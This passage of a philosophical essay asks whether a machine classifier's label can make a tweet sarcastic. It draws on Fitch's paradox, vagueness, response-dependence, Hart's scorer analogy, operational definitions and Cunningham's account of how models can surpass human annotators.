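Neil Tennant uses this difference to repair the principle. He limits it to statements that somebody could know without contradiction, which he calls Cartesian. "The tweet is sarcastic" qualifies, and line 2 doesn't. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig objected that he had given no reason for the limit except that it avoids the paradox. Tennant replied that the two sides actually disagree about the limited principle, since a realist thinks that a truth could be unknowable because of its subject matter and not merely because of its logical form. This is a good reply in the case of the tweet.

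Timothy Williamson, another Oxford philosopher, tried to revive the paradox within Tennant's limits. He combined an unknown truth p with the conditional "if anyone knows that p, the number of books on my desk is even". Nobody knows that p, so the conditional is trivially true, and by Tennant's principle somebody could know the combination. But anyone who knew it would know that p, so the number would have to be even. Swapping "even" for "odd" shows in the same way that the number would have to be odd. Tennant answered that one of the two combinations can't be Cartesian, because if there are 13 books, knowing the "even" version would imply that 13 is even.

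Dorothy Edgington keeps more of the original idea by distinguishing the situation someone is in from the situation she knows about. In another possible situation, a friend might have counted the blinks, and might know that in our situation the number was even and nobody ever knew it. This is consistent, because the friend is not in our situation. Williamson objected that nothing connects the possible friend to our situation, so it is unclear how her thoughts could be about it rather than a similar one. Edgington later focused on possible knowers who share the actual world's relevant history. That works fairly well for the lost tweet, because the friend who asks at noon shares all of our history until she asks.

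Intuitionists can respond by changing the logic. They accept that no truth is unknown, but not the step from there to "every truth is known", and *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) concludes that the paradox exists only from a classical standpoint. But their position has implausible consequences for ordinary facts. It still implies that if nobody ever knows that the author blinked an even number of times, then she didn't. The same reasoning applies to "she didn't", so they must also deny that there is any statement whose truth and falsity both stay unknown forever. They can say instead that not every statement is decided, which their logic treats as a different claim, but this seems a poor description of blinks that nobody counted.

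Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, rejects the step from line 2 to line 3, arguing that propositions are things people can grasp and that combining two graspable propositions doesn't always give a graspable one. The principle might then apply to p without applying to line 2. Some very complicated combinations could be ungraspable, but it is hard to believe that "she blinked an even number of times and nobody ever knows it" is one of them, because it is easy to understand.

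### Verifiable by whom?

"Knowable" is also ambiguous. *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* (Fan, 2023) lists several readings, including what someone would know after an announcement, what has a proof, and what someone has the capacity to know. None of these readings specifies who the knower is.

Restricting K to humans changes Fitch's result. No human could know that "p is true and no human ever knows it", but a machine could know it without contradiction. If the machine told people that p, however, and they came to know it by trusting the machine, the claim that no human ever knows p would be false. The same holds for "this tweet is sarcastic and no human ever knows it".

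Dummett's own standard, as Moretti quotes it, allows the observer to be "any creature with whom we might be able to communicate" and to use instruments where an event requires them. If any possible knower can verify a claim, a reliable machine can supply the verification, whether we count it as an observer or an instrument. The anti-realist would then have no objection to calling a tweet sarcastic even if every human reader missed the sarcasm. People with good reason to trust the machine could also learn of the sarcasm by asking it, so it wouldn't be beyond human discovery.

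But an anti-realist shouldn't make the verifier too powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Fitch places the anti-realist's idea of the knowable between what God would know and what humans actually know. If a tweet is sarcastic whenever an all-knowing being would know that it is, a realist has very little to deny. A machine is less powerful than that, and if it had only the words of the lost tweet, its judgement would still be a guess.

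The case for requiring a human verifier is stronger if it starts from Dummett's theory of meaning than if it rests on sarcasm being a human practice. Chess is a human practice too, and programs can tell when a king is in checkmate. The argument from Dummett is that "sarcastic" is a word in a human language, so its meaning has to show in what human speakers can do, and what makes it true of a tweet must be something they could recognise. Moretti makes a related point when he argues that Dummett wouldn't want to idealise his observers, because his account of truth comes from an account of meaning for beings with limited powers like ours.

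This argument justifies a limit, but not one that excludes machines. *Anti-realist Semantics* grants that the boundaries of "our possible awareness" may be controversial, and people routinely extend them with instruments. For example, doctors use X-rays to see broken bones. A deleted message recovered by a machine would work the same way, because people could recognise it as evidence of what the author meant. A verdict of "sarcastic" from an opaque machine would need some other connection to sarcasm, such as the machine's record on tweets whose authors replied. If its verdicts weren't connected to anything people could recognise as sarcasm, even in principle, the anti-realist could fairly say that it was detecting something else.

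### Tweets in the middle

So far the difficulty has been missing evidence, but some tweets may remain doubtful even when we have all of it. Imagine 101 authors, numbered 0 to 100, who all post the words of the bus tweet. They range from the petitioner, author 0, who is simply pleased, to the commuter, author 100, who is simply scornful. Each author means the words very slightly more as mockery than the one before. All of them keep complete and honest diaries, which we have read.

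Tweet 0 is sincere and tweet 100 is sarcastic. It seems that a tiny increase in mockery could never make a non-sarcastic tweet sarcastic. But if no single step makes the difference, tweet 100 isn't sarcastic either. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, and it arises for vague words generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness describes borderline cases as resistant to inquiry. Just as measuring a man at 1.8 metres doesn't settle whether he is tall, reading author 50's diary doesn't settle whether she was being sarcastic, and she may not know herself.

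Williamson still thinks there is a sharp boundary. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* explains that, on his view, the language has a single correct, sharp interpretation. So somewhere in the series, a tweet that isn't sarcastic is next to one that is. His reason is partly logical. Suppose "tweet 50 is sarcastic" is neither true nor false. If it isn't true, then tweet 50 isn't sarcastic. If it isn't false, then it is not the case that tweet 50 isn't sarcastic. These results contradict each other. Opponents have to reject part of this reasoning, usually the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes.

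*The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) argues that anyone who believes in sharp boundaries must make it credible that they exist and explain why we can't locate them. Williamson's explanation is that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose the boundary falls between tweets 52 and 53, and a reader correctly calls tweet 53 sarcastic. The boundary depends on how everybody uses the word "sarcastic", and if people had used it slightly differently, the boundary might have fallen between tweets 54 and 55. The reader would probably still have called tweet 53 sarcastic and been wrong, so she was too lucky to count as knowing. *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety* (Magidor and Kearns 2008) argues that this explanation fails even if sharp boundaries exist. It is also unclear why, if tweet 40 is borderline, a small shift around 52 should stop anyone from knowing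 that tweet 40 isn't sarcastic.

The other view is that there is no fact about whether tweet 50 is sarcastic. Its author was partly mocking, and the way people use "sarcastic" doesn't settle whether that was enough. This view is more natural, but it gets rid of sharp boundaries less easily than it seems to. If tweets 35 to 65 are neither sarcastic nor not sarcastic, there are two sharp boundaries, one before tweet 35 and one after tweet 65. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to buffer zones between true and false. Defenders can reply that "borderline" is also vague, but then they have to explain that vagueness.

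You can accept the realist's view of the lost tweet and still deny that there is a fact about tweet 50. Wright (1981), in *Dummett and Revisionism*, cites John McDowell's argument that accepting truths we can't detect doesn't immediately commit anyone to bivalence. Holding both views seems the most plausible position, because one honest answer from the lost tweet's author would have settled whether it was sarcastic, while author 50 has already told us everything without settling whether hers was. Williamson can fairly reply that his theory also predicts that author 50's diary wouldn't help, so this difference is a reason to prefer the no-fact view but doesn't refute his.

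Suppose one classifier processes the diaries and labels tweet 50 sarcastic with 99 per cent confidence, while another labels it not sarcastic with the same confidence. If Williamson is right, one label is correct and the other is wrong. But the correct label would count as knowledge only if that classifier's labels would have moved with the boundary had people's use of the word "sarcastic" put it elsewhere. Sensitivity to tiny differences between authors wouldn't be enough. Human testers couldn't confirm that a classifier tracks the boundary in this way by scoring it on the middle of the series, because they don't know the correct labels there.

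If there is no fact about whether tweet 50 is sarcastic, neither classifier has the right label, and the confidence of both is misplaced. More diaries or better training wouldn't show which label was correct. The accurate answer would be "borderline", which a two-label scheme doesn't allow.

Wright's *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* rejects gaps between true and false, but treats a borderline case as one in which two people can give conflicting verdicts without either being at fault. On this view, the first classifier may label tweet 50 sarcastic, but that label is no reason to think a reader who disagrees has missed something.

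A less confident classifier would avoid some of these problems, but its score could still mislead people. It might give 50 per cent to the lost tweet because half the people who post those words are being sarcastic, and 50 per cent to tweet 50 because the author's mockery was half-hearted. Finding a diary could move the first score close to 0 or 100, but the second score already takes the diary into account.

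## Could a verdict itself make a tweet sarcastic?

On one old view, a tomato is red because of how it looks to people, and soup is salty because of how it tastes to them. If sarcasm works the same way, a suitable judge's verdict would make the bus tweet sarcastic or sincere, and we would only have to ask whether a machine could be a suitable judge.

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts of this kind. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, quotes his definition, which ties them to "concepts of our responses in certain specified conditions". For sarcasm, the claim would be:

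*A tweet is sarcastic if and only if suitable judges in suitable conditions would judge it sarcastic.*

This account allows particular judges to be wrong. Anyone can misjudge the colour of a tomato by candlelight, and three readers who know nothing about the bus author may be in a similar position. The account also covers tweets that nobody has read, because it depends on what judges would say.

The claim could be true even if verdicts never made anything sarcastic, for the reason Socrates gave Euthyphro. Roughly, an object is square if and only if it would look square to normal people in normal conditions, but it looks square because it is square.

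Philip Pettit's version of response-dependence starts from how people learn words. As Yates summarises it, people first apply "red" to things that look red to them. They then learn to hold back when others disagree, and to discount any conditions that regularly produce disagreement. The conditions that remain count as normal. People plausibly learn "sarcastic" in a similar way, starting from remarks that strike them as mocking and learning to distrust that impression when they don't know the speaker.

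But Pettit's theory is about concepts, and it leaves open what the property is. "Red" might pick out the power to look red to us, or whatever feature of a surface gives it this power. Similarly, "sarcastic" might pick out whatever normally causes our impression of sarcasm, which could be the author's intention to mock. The encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories* recommends combining a response-dependent concept with a realist view of the property to anyone who wants to keep most of common sense. In *Siding with euthyphro*, Ásta (2010) argues that a response-dependent concept can, on certain assumptions, show that people confer the property on things. So the way we learn the word doesn't settle whether verdicts make tweets sarcastic.

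### Wright's four tests

Crispin Wright proposed four tests for whether the best judgements determine which things have a property or only track it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* applies them to several properties.

Wright first had to repair the biconditional, because judging something can change it. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. To judge its colour well, somebody has to turn on the light, which makes the chameleon turn green. Good judges would therefore call it green, even though it was red in the dark. Similarly, interviewing the bus author before she posted could annoy her so much that she became sarcastic. Wright therefore puts the conditions first: *if suitable conditions hold, then a tweet is sarcastic if and only if a suitable judge judges it so.* However, as Hindriks (2006) points out in *Acceptance-dependence*,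 this implies nothing about things outside those conditions. If judges have to know the author's situation, for example, it doesn't settle whether the tweet was sarcastic when the author died and left no trace of what she meant.

Wright thinks that redness passes all four tests. The equation is a priori because anybody who understands "red" can know, just by thinking about it, that attentive people with normal sight judge redness correctly in good daylight. It is substantial because the conditions are specified as daylight, attention and normal sight, rather than "whatever it takes to get the colour right". Yates shows that even squareness would qualify if the conditions were that generous. The conditions are independent because we can state them without assuming anything about which objects are red. Finally, Wright thinks there is no better explanation for the match between judgements and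 colours than that the judgements determine the colours.

Squareness does worse. People have to look at an object from several positions to judge its shape, so the conditions must require that it keep the same shape in the meantime. This assumes it already has a shape. Wright considers having several people look from different angles at once, which might solve this problem. But measurement still has more authority than looking on questions of shape, and we know only from experience that the two agree, so the equation isn't a priori.

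Pain shows why Wright needs the last test. Someone who judges that she is in pain may always be right, but this is because she feels the pain directly, and her judgement doesn't create it.

Suppose that the suitable judges of a tweet are attentive, fluent readers who know the author's situation. These conditions are substantial, but we can't know a priori that a tweet is sarcastic exactly when such readers would judge it so. The long-time complainer who finally got her Sunday service, and was sincerely glad, would mislead all of them. Nothing in the meaning of "sarcastic" rules this out. It is much harder to make sense of a tomato that looks red to everyone in good daylight but isn't red.

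We could require better judges, as Wright tried to do for the judgement that a remark of Jones's was "culpably insensitive". His judge examines Jones's motives and the consequences Jones could have foreseen, makes no mistake of fact or logic, and is a morally suitable person. The attempt fails because of the last condition, since we can't decide who is morally suitable without already answering moral questions. Requiring readers to have a good ear for irony causes similar trouble. It is hard to identify such readers except by checking who gets irony right, and for that we would already need to know which remarks were ironic.

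Requiring the readers to know what the author meant doesn't help either. It brings the equation much closer to being a priori, but if the author's meaning is what makes a tweet sarcastic, the conditions now contain the fact that the readers' judgement was supposed to determine. A better explanation of why informed readers are usually right is that authors mostly want such readers to recognise their sarcasm, and choose their words accordingly.

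These failures don't prove that sarcasm is independent of all judgement. Wright concludes that moral values are like neither colour nor shape, and the same might be true of sarcasm. Perceived sarcasm is different, because readers' verdicts do constitute it. But a machine that labels it only predicts what those readers would say.

### The author's own verdict

If sarcasm depends on what the author intends, the most promising candidate for a verdict that makes a tweet sarcastic is the author's own. Wright argues that people's judgements about their intentions help to determine what they intend, provided that they understand the relevant concepts, attend to the question and aren't deceiving themselves. The last condition looks like another whatever-it-takes condition, since there is no complete list of the ways people deceive themselves. Wright therefore drops it and presumes that people aren't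 deceiving themselves until their behaviour suggests otherwise. On this view, if the bus tweet's author judges as she types that she is mocking the company, then she is, unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a warm letter of thanks she sends the company that afternoon.

An author has this authority only over her own intentions, so no classifier could take it over. Even she doesn't have it over her later memories of those intentions or over the meaning of "sarcastic".

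Other philosophers hold that an interpreter's best judgement determines what someone intends, and a machine might serve as that interpreter. Yates reports Alex Byrne's objection to a similar theory of belief, on which a person believes something if a suitable interpreter would attribute that belief to her. Attributing a belief is itself a state of mind, so the theory explains facts about one mind by assuming facts about another. A classifier can output a label without having a mind, which would avoid this circularity if the label counted as a judgement. But Wright defines judging as endorsing what a sentence affirms, and it is doubtful that a program endorses anything by printing "sarcastic".

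### A classifier in the judge's place

With a classifier as the judge, Wright's equation becomes: *if the classifier is running normally on the full text of a tweet, the tweet is sarcastic if and only if the classifier labels it sarcastic.*

We can't know a priori that a classifier's labels match the facts about sarcasm. People understood "sarcastic" long before there were classifiers, and developers have to test a classifier to find out how often it is right. If the labels do match the facts, that is a discovery, like the agreement between looking and measuring.

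The classifier does well on substantiality because "Version 3 with these settings, given the whole tweet" is a more exact condition than "normal sight in good daylight". We could make the equation a priori by requiring an *accurate* classifier, but that would also make it trivial.

Whether the conditions are independent depends on how we chose the classifier. We can specify one by version number without assuming anything about which tweets are sarcastic. But there are countless possible classifiers, including one that labels every tweet about buses sarcastic, and they can't all determine the facts because they disagree. The obvious reason to prefer version 3 is its record of matching labels that people settled in some other way. If we ignore that record, the conditions are independent, but we have no reason to believe the equation.

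The classifier fails the last test too. Developers trained it on examples of sarcasm so that its labels would match actual sarcasm, and that training would explain even a perfect match.

Even if the machine detects sarcasm better than people do, its verdict doesn't make a tweet sarcastic. In the same way, measuring a shape with a ruler is a more accurate way to check whether it is square than judging by eye, but the measurement doesn't make it square.

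### Final verdicts and infallible ones

Suppose a platform has a page of travellers' praise for local services and uses a classifier to keep sarcastic posts off it. Nobody reviews the classifier's decisions. It labels the bus tweet sarcastic, so the tweet never appears on the page. The verdict could still be wrong, even though it is final.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew this distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in reply to people who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is. His chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* argues that law depends on general standards that many people can apply without further direction. It also compares courts to the scorer of a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Then they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. Players can still say what the score ought to be, but their statements no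 longer count officially. The scorer is supposed to apply the same rule, and he can get it wrong.

If the rule were instead that the score is whatever the scorer says, it would be a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". The scorer couldn't make a mistake in that game, and a player who stated the score before he did would only be predicting his ruling. But the scorer would also have no rule to guide him. Developers would have the same problem if "sarcastic" meant only "what our classifier labels sarcastic", because any set of labels would then be correct and they would have nothing to train the classifier towards. Yates mentions a similar worry about morality. Unless it is already settled which things are good, the judgement that something is good may have no definite content.

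In 2010 the baseball pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base, when the umpire Jim Joyce called the last runner safe. Video persuaded fans that the runner was out, and Joyce apologised, but Galarraga had lost his perfect game. *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong* (Griffioen, 2015) sets out the philosopher J. S. Russell's view that an umpire's call is first of all a report, which can be false even though it officially settles the matter. Russell draws on J. L. Austin's distinction between assessing damages and awarding them.

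Griffioen replies that the gap between "really" and "officially" safe is hard to maintain. The call allows the runner to stay on base, and the game continues from there. She defends the view that the call is at least part of what makes him safe. She is right that the call gives the runner the right to stay. But if it also settled everything else about whether he was safe, it would be hard to explain why Joyce apologised. A defender of her view could answer that Joyce was sorry for using his power badly, but it is simpler to say that he was sorry for misjudging when the runner reached the base.

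The bus tweet's author can say the same about the platform. She can't dispute that the classifier's verdict gave her tweet the status "kept off the praise page", but she can still say that the tweet was sincere.

Two platforms could run the same software, exclude the same posts and still have different rules. One excludes sarcastic posts and uses the classifier as its scorer, while the other excludes whatever the classifier labels sarcastic. If an engineer discovered that the classifier reacts to the word "bus", that would be a fault on the first platform. On the second, the classifier would still have applied the rule perfectly, and people could only complain that the rule was bad. A platform could also drift from one rule to the other. Hart thought that a game could survive occasional bad rulings, but that if a scorer regularly ignored the rule and the players went along with it, they would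 be playing a different game.

### Where the rule runs out

So far I have assumed that the scorer's rule always gives an answer. *Calling Balls and Strikes* would dispute that.

 

The law article *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026) argues that even judging a pitch involves interpretation, shaped by shared practices and unwritten principles about how people ought to play the game. Hart allowed for something similar in law. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he gave courts a creative role at the margins of rules and denied only that this role amounts to scorer's discretion.

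Hindriks applies this idea to whether an American law is constitutional. A law that plainly conflicts with the constitution is unconstitutional because of that conflict, whatever the Supreme Court is inclined to say. But some cases are indeterminate, and in those an actual ruling can settle whether the law is constitutional. The judges can rule either way, provided they meet certain conditions, such as having considered the relevant information and not having taken bribes.

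A verdict on sarcasm could work like this when an author means her words half as mockery and even her complete diary leaves the question open. If there is no fact about whether her tweet is sarcastic, a body with the authority to refine the word could rule that it is. Tweets like hers would then count as sarcastic for everyone who accepted that authority, but the ruling wouldn't show that her tweet had been sarcastic all along. Such a ruling also wouldn't help with the bus tweet if its author was simply bitter or pleased, because the ordinary meaning of the word already gives an answer.

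### Sarcasm as whatever the classifier detects

Somebody might accept all this and still propose to define sarcasm by the classifier. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended definitions of this type in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He held that a concept means no more than the operations by which we apply it. On this view, length measured with rods and length measured with light signals are strictly two concepts, even if the numbers agree. The psychologist Edwin Boring had written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, but he offered this as a starting point for research, to be extended with more evidence.

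An operational definition would make the label on the bus tweet easy to check, since anyone could run the classifier again. It would also remove disagreements between classifiers. If version 3 labels the tweet sarcastic and version 4 doesn't, each label would be correct under that version's definition. But then the developers couldn't claim that version 4 is better at detecting sarcasm, which was presumably why they built it.

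They could avoid this by tying the word permanently to version 3. Philosophers do something similar with colour. If surgery made red things look green to everyone, many would say that tomatoes were still red, because "red" depends on how things look to normal observers as they actually are now. Later versions could then give wrong verdicts about sarcasm, but version 3 never could. It is hard to see why version 3 should have that special status just because it was running when somebody wrote the definition.

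The more basic objection is that an operational definition replaces the original question with a different one. If a friend of the woman who tweeted about the bus asks "Was she being sarcastic?", he wants to know whether she was mocking the company. Telling him the classifier's label doesn't answer his question unless the label is evidence of whether she was. In ordinary English, "the classifier labelled it sarcastic, but she meant every word" could be true. Under the operational definition, the label alone makes the tweet sarcastic, whatever she meant.

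Defenders can reply that science often redefines words without changing what they refer to. People once judged temperature by touch but now trust thermometers more. The reply is fair, but it supports tracking. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave slightly different readings, and scientists tried to find out which were more accurate. They couldn't have asked that if temperature had meant the reading on a particular thermometer. A classifier might similarly become the instrument people trust most to detect sarcasm while remaining open to correction. Boring's definition is also easier to accept if researchers treat it as he did, as a provisional starting point.

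### Deferring to experts about a word

People often use words they can't apply reliably themselves. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Most people can't tell gold from a good imitation, but they can still talk about gold because they rely on experts who can test for it. Perhaps people could rely on a classifier in the same way to apply "sarcastic".

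We defer to experts to find out which things are gold, but their verdicts don't make anything gold. Putnam considers a metal that would have passed every test available in ancient Greece although it wasn't gold. He argues that the Greeks would have been wrong to call it gold, even though nobody at the time could have shown this. Deferring to experts makes sense because they might know something that the rest of us don't.

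Sarcasm, unlike gold, has no chemical structure for experts to discover. It may be closer to arthritis in an example Tyler Burge gave in 1979. A patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, and his doctor tells him he can't, because arthritis affects only joints. Experts' usage helps fix what the word "arthritis" covers, but the state of the patient's joints then determines whether he has it, and his doctor can misdiagnose him. Even if English speakers let a classifier settle which kinds of mockery count as sarcasm, the classifier could still be wrong about whether a particular author was mocking anyone.

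### When the machine's verdict would be enough

There is nevertheless a way for a machine's verdict to constitute a fact. Hindriks argues that Wright's account doesn't fit social concepts such as money, because those depend on how groups of people actually respond, and not on how a suitable judge would respond. He calls them acceptance-dependent. A group can also delegate its acceptance to an authority, which gives this rule:

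*Something has the status F in a given context if and only if the authority in that context declares that it does.*

Hindriks imagines a game in which a goal is scored if and only if the referee calls it. If a bribed referee calls a goal that she doesn't believe in, the score still changes. This helps the case that a machine's verdict could make a tweet sarcastic, because the score depends only on the call, and a classifier can issue a call whether or not it has beliefs.

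Suppose some friends start a contest in which a player scores a point for each tweet that version 3 labels sarcastic. They call these tweets "sarcastic" and agree not to dispute the results. In their contest, the classifier's label makes a tweet sarcastic. If they enter the bus tweet and version 3 labels it sarcastic, it scores a point, even if its author meant it sincerely. The three readers who took it as sincere would have no more reason to object than someone who disagrees with the shelf mark a librarian has given a book.

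But "sarcastic" now means something like "labelled sarcastic by version 3 in this contest". A tweet that nobody has entered isn't sarcastic in this sense, whatever its author meant, because the rule requires an actual declaration. A tweet could also be sarcastic in this contest but not in another that uses version 4. The classifier can make a tweet sarcastic only because the players accept its labels. If enough of them stopped, the labels would no longer score points, just as shells stop being money when people no longer accept them.

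Declaring that a word applies doesn't always make it apply. Hindriks points out that no authority can make something popular by declaring it popular, because popularity depends on many people liking it. Similarly, no declaration can change how readers took a tweet or what its author meant by it.

A whole society could still adopt the contest's meaning. In fifty years, all English speakers might call a tweet "sarcastic" exactly when a certain classifier labels it so, and consider the author's explanation irrelevant. They would be right to call the bus tweet sarcastic in their sense of the word, because people can use a word as they like. But they would need another word to ask whether its author had been mocking the company, and the classifier's label wouldn't settle that question.

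It could be difficult to tell whether a society had let the classifier's verdicts define sarcasm or had only come to trust them. In both cases people would repeat its labels and rarely question them. The difference would appear if they learned that the classifier had been reacting to the word "bus". If they then took back what they had said about the bus tweet, they had been treating the verdict as evidence of something other than the verdict itself.

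## Can a machine be better than the people who define the label?

A machine may not be able to judge language more accurately than people, since people settle what language means. Cunningham holds that a sentence means whatever the average person believes it means. He concludes that human performance is the ground truth on tasks like this, so by definition no computer could beat humans.

Whether that rules out a machine that does better than the three readers of the bus tweet depends on what "beating humans" means.

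### Four grades of superhuman

Cunningham defines four grades of "superhuman". He measures error by squaring the difference between an answer and the correct answer, then averaging over many questions. In the table, a is the correct answer, c is the machine's answer, hᵢ is person i's answer, n is the number of people, and E is the average over questions. The machine's error is E[(a − c)²].

| Grade | The machine's error is no greater than | Formula |
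|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of individual people's errors | (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Medium | the error of people's average answer | E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] |
| Strong | the error of the best person overall | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Super-strong | the error people would make if the best person for each question answered it | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] |

The medium grade is harder to reach than the weak one because people's errors partly cancel out when their answers are averaged. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and two people say 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, so their average squared error is 10. Their average answer is 11, which has a squared error of only 1. Cunningham points out that the medium and strong grades have no fixed order. A crowd of strangers may do better than its best member but worse than a friend of the author.

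For a yes-or-no label, the natural equivalent of the average answer is the majority's answer. If the majority's view defines whether a tweet is sarcastic, the majority is never wrong, so a machine can at best tie with it. A machine can't beat the super-strong benchmark either, because every tweet has some readers who side with the majority. But most readers will disagree with the majority on some tweets, and a machine that always matched the majority would have a lower error rate than any of those readers.

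Cunningham accepts this. He thinks computers can outperform people at interpreting language in the weaker senses, and his ceiling applies to the super-strong one.

### Five readers and ten thousand

Suppose that the author's intention determines whether a tweet is sarcastic, and that five readers judge it independently, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 30.9, 36.0 and 16.8 per cent, so the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. A machine that learned to reproduce the majority's labels would be equally accurate, although each reader it learned from is right only 70 per cent of the time.

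This depends heavily on the readers' independence. Suppose instead that a fifth of tweets mislead every stranger, because the words don't contain a fact the reader needs, and that each reader is right about the other tweets 87.5 per cent of the time. Each reader is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 78.7 per cent of the time, and adding more strangers could not raise that above 80 per cent. The bus tweet could easily be one of the misleading ones.

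Suppose a tweet is sarcastic if a majority of 10,000 readers say it is, and 6,000 of them say the bus tweet is sarcastic. A reader picked at random has a 60 per cent chance of giving the correct label, while a machine that reliably predicts the majority gives it every time. Three readers picked at random would all say "sincere" about 6 per cent of the time, and in those cases the machine would be right and all three would be wrong.

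People still define the label here. If 2,000 of those who said "sarcastic" changed their minds, the machine's label would become wrong even though the machine hadn't changed. People can also check the label with a poll, since a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly show which side has the majority. So a machine can be better at labelling than each of the people who define the label, and people can confirm that it is.

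A classifier can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other. If readers split 60 to 40 on each tweet, two of them picked at random agree only 52 per cent of the time, but a machine can match the majority every time. If developers scored it against one random reader's label, disagreement would limit its score to 60 per cent, which is still above the rate of agreement. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, which deals with positive and negative tweets, nevertheless proposes that annotators' agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. *SemClinBr*, which describes a collection of Portuguese clinical notes, quotes other researchers who treat agreement as a sign of how hard a task is and not as an upper bound.

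*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study similar to the poll of 10,000, but about manners. The researchers had 555 Americans' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 9, of how appropriate various behaviours were in various places, such as crying on a bus. They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behaviour and place. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, the model still beat 553 of the 555 participants. Three models released later in 2025 beat between 96 and 99 per cent of participants.

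The comparison favoured the model, because it had to predict the average rating while the participants only had to give their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues reply that rating a behaviour as appropriate already involves estimating a shared norm. That is fairly convincing for manners but less so for sarcasm, because a reader who calls the bus tweet sincere is guessing what its author meant and may not care what other readers would say. A fairer test would ask readers to predict the majority's answer too. The models also made some strange mistakes, such as GPT-4.5's estimate of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72. Different models tended to make similar errors, so averaging their estimates wouldn't remove them.

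### How an imitator can overtake the people it imitates

Developers often train a classifier to predict the labels people would give. Cunningham describes five ways such a classifier could be more accurate than the people it imitates.

The simplest reason is that people are inconsistent, and a machine that gives their typical answer every time avoids their random mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of human chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They explain this partly by low-temperature sampling, which makes a model favour its most probable move instead of choosing moves in proportion to their probability. For the bus tweet, a model that had learned the 60 to 40 split perfectly and answered in proportion to it would match the majority only 60 per cent of the time, the same as a randomly chosen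 reader. If it always gave its most probable answer, it would match the majority every time.

Psychologists had found something similar long before language models. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions about people with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas generally did as well or better. Researchers had fitted most of these formulas to actual outcomes. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg instead built formulas to imitate 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, fitting one formula to each clinician's judgements. Most of the formulas matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians they imitated did.

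Cunningham lists this research under a different mechanism, but noise explains Goldberg's result better. Each formula weighted the test scores roughly as its clinician did, but it applied those weights the same way every time, whereas a clinician could get tired or distracted. Goldberg could show that the formulas were better only because he had diagnoses that didn't come from the clinicians he was testing. If he had scored the formulas against the clinicians' own judgements, every difference would have counted as the formula's mistake.

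Cunningham's second mechanism is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question about fish will answer like someone who studies fish. A model might similarly learn about bus tweets from commuters and about football tweets from fans. This works badly on subjects where the people who talk most know least, and Cunningham gives conspiracy theories as an example.

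Interpolation means combining what different people know. One annotator may know that the company cancelled the 7.40, and another that this author writes "so glad" only about things she hates. Neither can label the bus tweet confidently, but a machine that has learned from both could. Cunningham's mathematical model includes a similar case, in which two people each learn one of two quantities and the machine answers a question that requires both. He adds that this works only if people stick to what they know. If both annotators guessed about everything, the machine would probably learn the average of their guesses, and would do worse than each annotator on the subject she knows.

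A machine may also have better priors, or assumptions about what patterns to expect. It might then notice a pattern in how sarcastic people punctuate that no linguist has described. Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model outperforming people in this way.

The last mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can recognise a good joke without being able to say what makes it good, and a machine that predicts their reactions can use that knowledge to search for new jokes. This mechanism seems more useful for writing sarcastic tweets than for labelling them, because an annotator already uses her tacit knowledge when she reads a tweet.

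*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways for a model to surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. These roughly correspond to noise, specialisation and interpolation. The researchers trained models on text from simulated experts who each knew different things, and found that some kinds of diversity in the data helped the models outperform those experts.

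### Readers nobody can poll

Cunningham makes one exception to his ceiling. The word "buffalo", repeated several times with some capitals, forms a grammatical English sentence, because it can mean a city, an animal or "to bully". Arguably no human would work out what the sentence means without a prompt. But he thinks a computer plausibly could, even if it had learned only from how people understand ordinary sentences.

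He considers such exceptions too rare to matter much, but this one is a problem for his definition. If a sentence meant only what the average person believes it means, the buffalo sentence would have no meaning for the computer to find. It seems to have one because people would accept that reading once somebody explained it. So the meaning is determined by readers who have heard the explanation, and actual readers may not have heard it.

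Cunningham's description of content moderation involves a similar step. He writes that platforms typically take the correct label to be either the majority vote of paid raters or the "reflective judgment" of a senior employee. Anyone at the company can ask the senior employee, but if she has 400 posts left to review, her answer may not be her reflective judgement. Giving her an afternoon to think would easily fix that.

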